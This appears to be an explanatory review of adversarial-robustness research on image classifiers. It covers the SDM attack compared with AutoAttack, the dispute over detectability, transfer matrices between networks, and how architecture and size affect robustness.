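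Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) first lowers the probability of the correct label. In later stages it lowers the second-largest probability, then the third-largest and so on, which leaves more probability for the strongest wrong label. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 CIFAR-10 images where C&W succeeded, and SDM failed on only 20 of these.

Across four kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM alone had an average success rate 0.25 points below AutoAttack's and used 15% to 20% of the computation. When Liu, Hu and colleagues replaced APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack, the attack became 0.41 points stronger than the original. On Swin-L, a large ImageNet transformer, SDM reached 70.3% in about 3 hours, while AutoAttack reached 70.5% in 112 hours.

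SDM therefore looks like a good way to save computation while making the attack slightly stronger. The four defences rank in the same order under APGD, SDM, AutoAttack and the combination, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a defence called MART seems 7.9 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training under APGD alone, but only 3.6 points under AutoAttack.

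There are also reasons to wait before replacing AutoAttack with SDM. Liu, Hu and colleagues chose SDM's number of cycles, stages and steps using two of the four defences on which they then tested it. They acknowledge that new architectures or datasets may need different settings, whereas AutoAttack's main attraction is that it needs no tuning. SDM's losses also use probabilities instead of logits, so very large logits could probably mask its gradients as they do with cross-entropy. The published tests, mostly on adversarially trained networks, don't examine this.

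### The objection that AutoAttack is easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack is too strong to be realistic. They say its changes at a budget of 8/255 are so conspicuous that a simple detector would catch nearly all of them before they did any harm.

Their detector applies a Fourier transform to either the picture or the network's internal features, separating coarse patterns from fine ones. A standard classifier then learns to tell altered pictures from clean ones. To score an attack, they multiply its success rate by the share of altered pictures that the detector misses. On an undefended Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, DeepFool and C&W all fooled the network on 100% of pictures. When the detector used the network's features, it missed 0.3% of the pictures altered by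 AutoAttack, 47% for DeepFool and 41% for C&W.

They also report that AutoAttack gets weaker as pictures get larger, but this is true only of the share of attacks that go undetected. With a detector that saw only the pictures, that share fell from 11% on ImageNet pictures 32 pixels wide to 4% at 64 pixels, while AutoAttack's success rate against the network itself stayed at 100%.

Part of the difference comes from the attacks' objectives. DeepFool and C&W minimize the change needed to fool the network, whereas APGD maximizes the loss within the budget, with no penalty for using all of it. An undefended network usually fails at a small fraction of 8/255, so most of AutoAttack's change is unnecessary and makes the attack easier to detect. Lorenz and colleagues also tested smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easier to detect than its rivals, but even then APGD's objective doesn't favor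 small or inconspicuous changes.

Detecting an attack and classifying correctly under attack are different defences. If AutoAttack finds a change within the budget that alters the label, the network is not robust on that picture, even if a detector would easily spot the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a reason to care about this even without an attacker. A system that fails once in a billion cases has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random tests, but a deliberate search may find the failure.

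The attacks used to test the detector also weren't designed to evade it. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, could search for pictures that fool both the detector and the network. Tramèr and colleagues got past many detection defences by making an altered picture's internal features match those of an ordinary picture from another class. The low undetected shares are therefore upper limits on the detector's weakness only for the attacks tested, and an adaptive attack could raise them.

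Lorenz and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn against using a RobustBench score to predict how a system will perform in use. Croce and colleagues also say that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. It is also fair to ask whether rankings on small CIFAR-10 images carry over to larger ones, but Lorenz and colleagues' experiments can't answer that because they used one undefended architecture and ranked no defences.

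## Transferability: testing one network's adversarial examples on another

An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can make adversarial examples on another network, the source model, and then try them on the target. *Transferability* is the degree to which this works. A benchmark of transferability measures how easily each network is fooled by other networks' examples and how well its own examples fool the others.

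### The transfer matrix

Su and colleagues presented their transfer results as matrices, with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. For an untargeted attack, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the *error rate*, the share of examples made on network $i$ that network $j$ misclassifies. For a targeted attack, it is the *matching rate*, the share to which network $j$ gives the attacker's chosen label $t$:

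$$E_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of examples with } C_j(x'_i) \neq y}{N_i}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of examples with } C_j(x'_i) = t}{N_i} .$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of pictures attacked on network $i$. On the diagonal, the source and the target are the same network, so the entries are white-box success rates. The other entries in the 2018 study cover its 306 pairs of different networks. For targeted attacks, Su and colleagues used a looser matching rate, which counts an example if the chosen label is among the target model's five most probable labels.

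The rate also depends on what happens to examples that failed on the source model. The table shows two invented attacks on 800 pictures.

| | Strong source attack | Weak source attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fool the source | 600 | 200 |
| Of these, also fool the target | 330 | 110 |
| Failed examples that fool the target anyway | 30 | 50 |
| Transfer rate, all 800 examples | 45% | 20% |
| Transfer rate, successful examples only | 55% | 55% |

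Su and colleagues compute the transfer rate over all examples, including those that failed on the source model. This is the rate an attacker would get in practice, but a low rate may only mean that the attack failed on the source model. For instance, with a confidence margin of 40, C&W and the elastic-net attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, so the rates in that network's row would be low even if its few successful examples transferred well.

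Errors that the target model already makes raise the measured transfer rate. Su and colleagues checked only that the source model classified each picture correctly. Going by the published accuracies, NASNet gets about 827 of the 1,000 pictures right and AlexNet about 569. AlexNet must therefore misclassify at least 258 of the 827 pictures that NASNet gets right, or 31%, before they are altered.

A target network's error rate on adversarial examples can include pictures it would misclassify without an attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report the figures needed to correct for this in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. They tested 23 transfer attacks at an l-infinity budget of 16/255 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that four standard convolutional networks all classified correctly. Another target model, an adversarially trained network, had an error rate of 22.2% on the unaltered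 pictures and 22.1% on PGD examples made on a standard ResNet-50, so the attack did not raise its error rate.

### Moving pictures between networks of different sizes

Resizing an adversarial example averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel the attack. If the attack raises one pixel by 0.05 and lowers the next by 0.05, their average doesn't change. This is presumably why resizing reduced transfer in the 2018 study. Su and colleagues instead used cropping and white borders, which don't change the remaining pixel values.

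Cropping and padding also change the target model's input. With the input sizes in the released code, cropping a NASNet example for a MobileNet keeps 46% of its area, and padding a MobileNet example for NASNet fills 54% of the input with a white border. A simple control would be to crop or pad the unaltered pictures in the same way and measure the target model's error rate on them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, avoided the problem by resizing all the pictures to 224 pixels before the attack.

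### Why a minimal change transfers badly

In the untargeted tests of 2018, examples from FGSM, the weakest white-box attack, transferred best, followed by those from I-FGSM and the elastic-net attack. Examples from C&W, which is designed to find the smallest l2 distortion, transferred worst.

A geometric example shows why this can happen. Suppose the source model changes its label once a picture has moved 1.0 in one direction, and the target model changes its label after 1.2 in another direction, 60 degrees from the first. Moving the picture a distance $d$ in the source model's direction moves it only $d \cos 60° = 0.5d$ in the target model's direction, so the target model changes its label at $d = 2.4$. A perfect minimum-distortion attack stops at 1.0 and doesn't transfer, while an attack that uses a whole budget of 3 does.

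As expected, Su and colleagues found that adversarial examples from C&W and the elastic-net attack transferred better with a larger confidence margin $\kappa$, which pushes the image further past the point where its label changes. Both attacks still transferred much less well than I-FGSM.

The comparison isn't a fair test of the algorithms because the distortions were so different. Su and colleagues ran their I-FGSM transfer tests at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which allow each colour value to change by about 25, 51 and 76 of its 255 steps. C&W with no margin typically needs less than one step. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) tried to compare the attacks more fairly. They tested FGSM, I-FGSM and C&W on VGG and Inception-type networks with deliberately strong settings, clipped the changes to an l-infinity limit, and assessed the final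 images with SSIM, which measures how similar two images look.

### More rounds can mean worse transfer

Distortion can't explain why FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM at the same budget. Su and colleagues also found that I-FGSM usually transferred better with fewer rounds. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows the same pattern on newer networks. They tested more than 100 attacks on 13 target models, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The source model was ResNet-50 in most cases. The table gives error rates (%) for three of the attacks.

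| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

I-FGSM's adversarial examples fooled the source model almost every time, but they fooled all four other networks less often than single-step examples did. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe this as overfitting. Each round follows the source model's gradient more closely, including details that other networks don't share. Momentum carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds, which smooths out some of these details.

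Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum reach their best transfer rate within about ten rounds and can then get worse, while other attacks have not yet converged by then. A benchmark that stops every attack after ten rounds therefore favours those with momentum. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of rounds.

Unequal computation has distorted other comparisons too. Many attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the picture. In tests from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, a method called VT had a success rate of 68.6% with 20 copies, while an older method, DI, had 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), which compares more than 30 methods on ten networks, also warns of unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

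Absolute transfer rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare even when the budget is the same. Using a standard ResNet-50 as the source at 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 72.7% for PGD against VGG-19, while Wang, Ge and colleagues report 36.5% for the nearly identical I-FGSM against VGG-16. The different target models and numbers of rounds may account for some of this gap. The version of ResNet-50 may also matter, since Wang, Ge and colleagues note that a popular software library has replaced its ResNet parameters with more robust ones. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because many studies skip the rounding that would occur in a real attack.

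### Targeted transfer

In the 2018 study, untargeted examples transferred much better than targeted ones for every attack. An untargeted example transfers if the second network gives any of the 999 wrong labels, whereas a targeted one transfers only if the second network gives the same wrong label as the first.

For many newer attacks, targeted examples still transfer much less often than untargeted ones. BSR, one such attack in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture before computing each gradient. Its untargeted examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of pictures and a vision transformer on 54.3%. Its targeted examples produced the chosen label on only 27.2% of pictures for VGG-16 and 4.4% for the transformer, even with 300 rounds instead of ten.

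But targeted transfer can work. L2T, which learns which combination of image changes to apply in each round, produced the chosen label on 80.5% of pictures for VGG-16 and 84.3% for Swin. The very low targeted rates of 2018 were therefore partly due to the attacks available at the time.

### VGG networks and architecture families

In the matrices of Su and colleagues, examples made on VGG 16 and VGG 19 transfer at high rates to almost all the other networks, for every attack and for both goals. Other networks' examples mostly transfer within their own family. For I-FGSM at a budget of 0.3, untargeted transfer between networks of different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet or VGG family is close to 100%, but transfer to other families can be much lower.

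Su and colleagues suggest that VGG examples transfer because VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutions, which all the other networks also contain. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the two VGG networks differ from the rest in other ways, including their very large parameter counts. They also note that which family produces the most transferable examples can depend on the attack.

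Because adversarial examples tend to transfer best within an architecture family, someone who wants to know a hidden model's architecture can try examples made on several families and see which work best. This would be less reliable on a network with an unusual training history, since the 2018 study included no adversarially trained networks.

Transfer can also be asymmetric. VGG 16 examples transferred very well to Inception-v2, but Inception-v2 examples transferred poorly to VGG 16. One possible reason is that the networks differ in how far an input must move before its label changes. Another is that real networks are not flat, so the direction an attack follows depends on where it starts and how it moves. Prior errors can't explain the asymmetry. They should make the rate for examples going to VGG 16 slightly higher, because it is the less accurate network. The angle in the geometric example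 can't explain it either, because it is the same in both directions.

### When the budget is large enough to damage the picture

A high untargeted transfer rate might mean that two networks share a weakness, or that the attack has degraded the image so badly that any network would have trouble classifying it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the usual test, an untargeted attack at 16/255, can't distinguish between these explanations.

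Adversarial examples were generated on a standard ResNet-50 with seven attack methods, then tested on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The table gives the average transfer rates (%) for PGD and for OPS, the strongest of the seven.

| Test | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

OPS still fooled the source model on at least 96% of pictures in all three tests, so the fall is due to worse transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all transfer attacks change the picture more visibly than PGD does within the same l-infinity budget, according to five measures of image similarity. This finding provides some indirect support for the damage explanation.

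However, the drop at 4/255 is weak evidence of damage on its own, because a smaller budget also stops transfer in the geometric example, where the two networks do share a direction. Targeted transfer also gives mixed evidence. L2T, which was not among the seven attacks, produced the chosen label on most pictures for several standard networks at 16/255, and general damage would be unlikely to produce one particular label out of 1,000. A more direct test would be to give each picture a perturbation made for a different picture, at the same budget, and count the errors that remain.

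The objection applies even more to the 2018 study, whose I-FGSM transfer budgets ranged from 1.6 times to almost five times 16/255. Its absolute error rates are therefore weak evidence about attacks that a person wouldn't notice. The family pattern is more credible, because a given target model does worse on examples from some sources than from others. If damage were the main cause, it should do about equally badly on all of them.

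### Shared architecture or shared training

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also criticize researchers for crediting transfer to a shared architecture when shared training may be the cause. They tested this at 4/255 on two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. PGD examples from the standard network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of pictures, and examples from the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one on 5.6%. The other six attacks reached at most 2.2% in the first direction and 6.4% in the second.

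So sharing an architecture isn't enough for good transfer. This is consistent with the 2018 finding, because all the networks tested then had standard training. But it's unclear how much of the family pattern came from architecture, since networks in one family often come from the same group and use similar training recipes.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose four controls:

1. Use a small budget, 4/255, for untargeted attacks. This is their main test.
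2. Also run targeted attacks at 16/255, which general damage is less likely to help.
3. Test transfer between a standard and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture.
4. Use only pictures that every network in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

The fourth control removes the prior errors that complicated the earlier examples, but it leaves a set of easier pictures. The second depends on the attack, as L2T's results show. A low targeted rate may just mean the attack was too weak.

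### Adjusting for the target model's own robustness

A low transfer rate can also mean that the target model is hard to fool by any method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the transfer rate by the white-box success rate on the target model:

$$\text{normalised transfer rate} = \frac{\text{transfer success rate from source to target}}{\text{white-box success rate on the target}} .$$

The next table shows their success rates (%) for four adversarially trained classifiers under PGD at 4/255. Rows are source models and columns are target models. They used 500 images that all the networks classified correctly.

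| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fool ViT-B 8.4% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time, a sixfold gap. ViT-B is also three times as easy to fool when the attacker has full access to the network (42.0% against 14.2%). Dividing each transfer rate by the full-access rate gives 0.20 for ViT-B and 0.10 for ConvNeXt-B, which reduces the gap to twofold.

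A weak white-box attack inflates the ratio, because its success rate is the denominator. Swin-B examples fooled ViT-B about equally often with PGD (13.6%) and OPS (13.8%). But the white-box success rate on ViT-B is only 17.4% with OPS, compared with 42.0% with PGD, so the normalised rate is 0.79 with OPS and 0.32 with PGD. A target network that masks its gradients would also weaken the white-box attack, and so would seem unusually vulnerable to transfer. Using the strongest available white-box attack for every denominator would reduce this problem.

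### What adversarially trained networks share

The average transfer rate between different networks in the matrix is 5.8%. The rate from the standard ResNet-50 to its adversarially trained counterpart is 0.4%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks come to share weaknesses, even when their architectures differ.

To check this without relying on attack success, they compared the networks' gradients. They marked each colour value +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient's magnitude was below a threshold, and calculated the cosine similarity of the resulting maps. For example, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −1) share one of their two nonzero values and have a similarity of 0.5. The similarity was close to zero between standard networks, and between standard and adversarially trained ones, but clearly positive among the adversarially trained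 networks.

The shared weakness is real but small at this budget. The transferred attacks failed on about 94% of the pictures, and with 500 pictures, the standard error of a 5% rate is about one percentage point. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is much too strong for these classifiers at 4/255. At 16/255, the average transfer rate rose to 37.2%, but image damage could again account for part of the increase.

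Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into features, and a language model uses these to write the answer. They kept the language model fixed (LLaVA-1.5-7B) and changed only the encoder. CLIP is the standard encoder, and the other three were adversarially trained. Each entry is the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong at 4/255.

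| Source encoder | CLIP | SimCLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 7.0 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 13.8 |

This comparison isolates the effect of training better than the classifier matrix does, because all four encoders have the same architecture. Adversarial examples made on CLIP hardly affected the other three encoders, but those made on FARE worked almost as well on SimCLIP as SimCLIP's own examples did, with a normalised rate of 11.6/12.8 = 0.91. The rates might be lower between complete systems from different developers, since all the systems tested here use the same language model.

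### Adversarially trained networks as source models

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether adversarial training also makes a network's adversarial examples transfer better to other networks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 and took the standard versions from a public collection.

The transfer test used four small source architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger target architectures. Each had a standard and an adversarially trained version, giving 8 source networks and 16 target networks, or 128 pairs. The adversarial examples were made at 16/255 from 2,000 validation pictures, two per class, with an attack called MIG that combines momentum with gradients averaged over versions of the picture at different brightness levels.

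Awad and colleagues report the target model's accuracy on all 2,000 pictures, so a lower figure means the attack transferred better. Because the adversarially trained targets have lower clean accuracy, the table also shows the share of clean accuracy that the attack removed, calculated from the paper's averages.

| Source training | Target training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under transfer (%) | Share of accuracy lost |
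|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.9 | 58% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 78.3 | 26.6 | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 64.3 | 48.1 | 25% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 64.3 | 13.2 | 80% |

Adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those made on standard networks. The advantage was modest when the target was a standard network and very large when it was adversarially trained.

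The budget is eight times the one used in training, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues' objection about image damage applies here too. But damage can't easily explain the whole result, because examples from standard sources had the same budget and reduced the adversarially trained targets' accuracy by only a quarter. Two other studies also support this result. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found better transfer among adversarially trained classifiers at 4/255, and when Zhao and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source, the error rate of their adversarially trained target rose from 22.1% to 62.0%.

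The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the strong transfer among the adversarially trained networks may come from their similar training recipes. Awad and colleagues trained all of these networks themselves, with one recipe for the convolutional networks and another for the transformers, while the standard networks had been trained with a variety of recipes.

The results for individual pairs also show that architecture still matters. For standard targets in the same family as the source, the standard source was the better one in three of the four families:

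| Source and standard target | Target accuracy, standard source (%) | Target accuracy, adversarially trained source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4 | 22.9 |
| MobileNetV2 to MobileNetV3-Large | 21.3 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 33.9 | 39.5 |

Among the adversarially trained networks, examples from ViT-Tiny cut ViT-Base's accuracy to 6.9%, while those from the three convolutional sources left it between 16.8% and 21.5%. Examples from the convolutional sources lowered the accuracy of convolutional targets more than ViT-Tiny's did. The 2018 finding that examples transfer better within an architecture family largely holds when the source and target have the same kind of training.

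Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes networks rely on features that people would also recognise and that many networks share. In their example, a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few such pictures make the idea plausible but don't test it. The gradient comparison by Wang, Zheng and colleagues is better evidence that adversarially trained networks are sensitive to the same parts of a picture.

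Awad and colleagues recommend that robustness evaluations also report how well a network's adversarial examples transfer to other networks. In a transfer matrix, this would be the average of the network's row, but that average depends heavily on the choice of target models. When the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 replaces the standard one as the source, average accuracy falls from 28.5% to 23.6% for standard targets and from 49.0% to 11.2% for adversarially trained targets.

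## Whether architecture matters more than size

Su and colleagues compared 18 networks and concluded that architecture affects robustness more than model size does. Networks in the same family took similar amounts of distortion to fool, even when they differed in depth and parameter count, but the amount varied between families. Their main example compared AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters and was the most robust network in the study, with MobileNet-0.50-160, which has 1.4 million and was among the most vulnerable. They also found that deeper networks in the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families took slightly more l-infinity distortion to fool.

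### What the 18 networks can show

The example is a poor one because the two networks differ in both architecture and size. If size alone determined robustness, we would also expect AlexNet to be more robust than a network with about a fortieth of its parameters.

Parameter count alone doesn't determine distortion. AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 are about the same size, but their estimated distortions differ by a factor of about two. Su and colleagues plotted the distortions without listing them, so these estimates come from a curve they fitted to six networks, including these two. The curve gives an l-infinity distortion of about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.018 for ResNet-v2-152. For VGG 16, another of the six, which has 138 million parameters, it gives about 0.026.

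The three networks also differ in clean accuracy, by up to 21 points, and the fitted curve predicts distortion from accuracy alone, so comparing them doesn't show that architecture explains the differences in robustness. AlexNet might be hard to fool because of how its layers work, or because of whatever makes inaccurate networks hard to fool in general.

The similarity within families is also weaker evidence than it seems. The two VGG networks differ in size by only 4%, so they would have similar robustness even if size mattered a lot. The Inception networks are a better test, since the largest has eight times as many parameters as the smallest. But networks in a family also tend to have similar accuracy and training recipes, and either could produce the clusters.

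The finding about depth slightly weakens the case that architecture matters more than size. A ResNet with 152 layers has more than twice as many parameters as one with 50, so any benefit from depth could equally come from size.

The question is also flawed because the number and width of a network's layers are part of its architecture and determine its size. An experiment can test whether networks with equal parameter counts differ more in robustness than larger and smaller versions of one design. This requires training many networks in the same way, preferably adversarially, since all 18 networks in the 2018 study had standard training and were easy to fool.

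### Where the parameters are

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran such an experiment on WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer ResNet with ten times the usual width. Its blocks form three groups of five, called stages. The resolution halves and the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, so a typical block in the last stage has about 16 times as many parameters as one in the first.

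Researchers in one study varied the depth of a three-stage network, giving each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks. They trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 8/255, then attacked them with 20-step PGD at the same budget. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points.

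The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It had about half the parameters of the standard network, which came 45th. The top five all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the standard network less robust, while removing them from the last stage made it more robust. But removing the last stage altogether lowered robustness by 2 points.

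The top-scoring network may have come first partly by luck, because Huang, Wang and colleagues chose it by its score on the test images. With 10,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the best of 125 scores is likely to be an overestimate. The pattern among the top five networks is more credible than their exact order.

Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. With widths of 10, 10 and 4 instead of 10 throughout, the network had 17 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 55.0%. They then scaled all three widths up and down together:

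| Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.6 | 50.9 |
| 4.27 | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| 17.05 | 87.0 | 55.0 |
| 38.33 | 87.7 | 55.3 |
| 68.12 | 88.1 | 55.4 |

Increasing size improves robust accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 alone the benefit shrinks quickly. The first fourfold increase added 3.2 points, and the next sixteenfold increase added only 1.3.

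Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the harm done by a large last stage with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. For a network whose layers have $h_j$ units and random weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, they prove that the expected constant satisfies

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

A layer with 100 input and 100 output units contributes a factor of $20\sigma$, and one with 400 of each contributes $40\sigma$. Widening a layer therefore raises the limit, and each added layer multiplies it by another such factor.

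This explanation is weak on its own. Trained weights aren't random, and common ways of initialising a network make $\sigma$ smaller in wider layers, which can cancel the effect of width. The formula also treats all layers alike, so it can't explain why extra capacity hurts only in the last stage. Their measurements are more useful. They divided the change in a network's output under attack by the change in the picture, and found that narrowing the last stage lowered this ratio for the whole network, while narrowing the first stage didn't. They conjecture that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

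The same study directly compares architecture families under adversarial training. With the same training method and AutoAttack at 8/255, VGG-11 had a robust accuracy of 39.8% with 9.2 million parameters, DenseNet-121 reached 50.3% with 7.0 million, and a WideResNet reached 49.2% with 66.5 million. These results support the 2018 conclusion better than the 2018 data do, because DenseNet-121 beat a larger network by ten points and matched another nearly ten times its size.

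### Redesigning the network at equal computation

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, extended this work to more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks. They tested 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths, and found no substantial correlation between robustness and either total depth or total width. Their best networks had a small last stage. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, but robustness fell rapidly when networks became too deep and narrow.

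They also changed the blocks, for example by placing the activation function (the simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero) before each convolution instead of after it, or by splitting the convolutions into several smaller ones that feed into each other. The basic block of the WideResNets did better in small networks, while the "bottleneck" block, which narrows the features before its main convolution and widens them afterwards, did better in large ones. So the effect of architecture depends on size, and a ranking of designs at one size may not hold at another.

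The final networks, called RobustResNets, combine the new block with the new depths and widths. The table compares them with standard WideResNets on CIFAR-10. All the networks were trained with the same method and no extra data, then tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. The networks in each row use roughly the same amount of computation per image.

| Computation (billions of operations) | WideResNet: parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) | RobustResNet: parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
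|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.5 | 51.7 | 19.2 | 54.4 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 55.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 52.6 | 75.9 | 55.8 |
| 40 | 267 | 52.8 | 147 | 56.3 |

The smallest RobustResNet is more robust than a WideResNet with 14 times as many parameters. At the same level of computation, switching from a WideResNet to a RobustResNet adds between 2.8 and 3.5 points. Increasing computation eightfold adds 1.1 points for WideResNets and 1.9 for RobustResNets.

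A new design doesn't automatically improve robustness. Huang, Lu and colleagues also tested two networks that other groups had found by automated search for robust architectures, both with about 33 million parameters. One reached 47.5%, well below the ordinary WideResNet, and the other reached 52.9%.

### More data makes size matter more

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can learn their peculiarities instead of something general. This could explain why extra parameters add so little. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, provide a test, because they trained WideResNets of three sizes both with and without a million synthetic images from a generative model. They also trained redesigned versions of each network, with new depths and widths, a different first layer and different blocks. These are the robust accuracies (%) under AutoAttack at 8/255:

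| Parameters (millions) | Standard design, no extra images | Redesigned, no extra images | Standard design, 1 million extra | Redesigned, 1 million extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 61.7 | 65.1 |
| 67 | 49.4 | 51.8 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| 267 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 65.0 | 66.3 |

Increasing the standard design from 37 to 267 million parameters added 1.7 points without the extra images and 3.4 points with them. For the redesigned networks, the gain rose from almost nothing to 1.2 points. Larger networks do seem to need more data to benefit from their size.

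The benefit of the redesign also shrank as the networks grew. With a million extra images, it fell from 3.45 points at 37 million parameters to 1.31 points at 267 million. With 50 million synthetic images, the redesign improved the largest network by only 0.38 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%. The same architecture gained more than five points when trained on the larger image set instead of the smaller one, though some of that gain probably came from longer training.

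The redesign's benefit also depends on the training method. For the 37-million-parameter network trained without extra images, the redesign added 3.5 points with ordinary adversarial training but only 0.3 with TRADES, the variant that balances clean and robust accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues also used TRADES, and their redesign gained almost three points on a similar network. So the two redesigns aren't interchangeable, although both groups recommend deeper and narrower networks.

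### ImageNet at a fixed number of parameters

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and a design that suits them may not suit larger photographs. For *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet. They kept most of them at about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50, so that a component wouldn't seem better just because it made the network larger. To reduce computation, they used a fast form of adversarial training with single-step attacks, and trained only the finished designs with the full method.

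*Robust Principles* reports the cumulative effect of the main changes. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and robust accuracy is measured with ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| More and narrower blocks, with only one in the last stage | 25.8 | 57.9 | 33.9 |
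| Slower reduction of the picture's resolution at the input | 25.9 | 58.0 | 34.9 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 | 60.2 | 36.4 |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function | 26.2 | 62.0 | 39.7 |

Squeeze-and-excitation is a small add-on that learns how much weight to give each channel for each image. The whole redesign adds nine percentage points of robust accuracy and half a million parameters. Peng and colleagues trained each version three times, and the results varied between runs by much less than these gains.

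With full adversarial training, the redesign raised the 26-million-parameter network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1%. Enlarging the original design to 127 million parameters raised it only to 42.0%. The redesigned network also improved with size, reaching 46.3% at 46 million parameters and 48.9% at 104 million. These ImageNet results appear in both of the group's papers, so they count as one piece of evidence.

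Robustness also depends on how the extra parameters are used. Peng and colleagues enlarged a 46-million-parameter network to 104 million parameters in two ways. Widening the network raised robust accuracy under PGD from 42.1% to 43.8%, while enlarging its filters lowered it to 40.7%.

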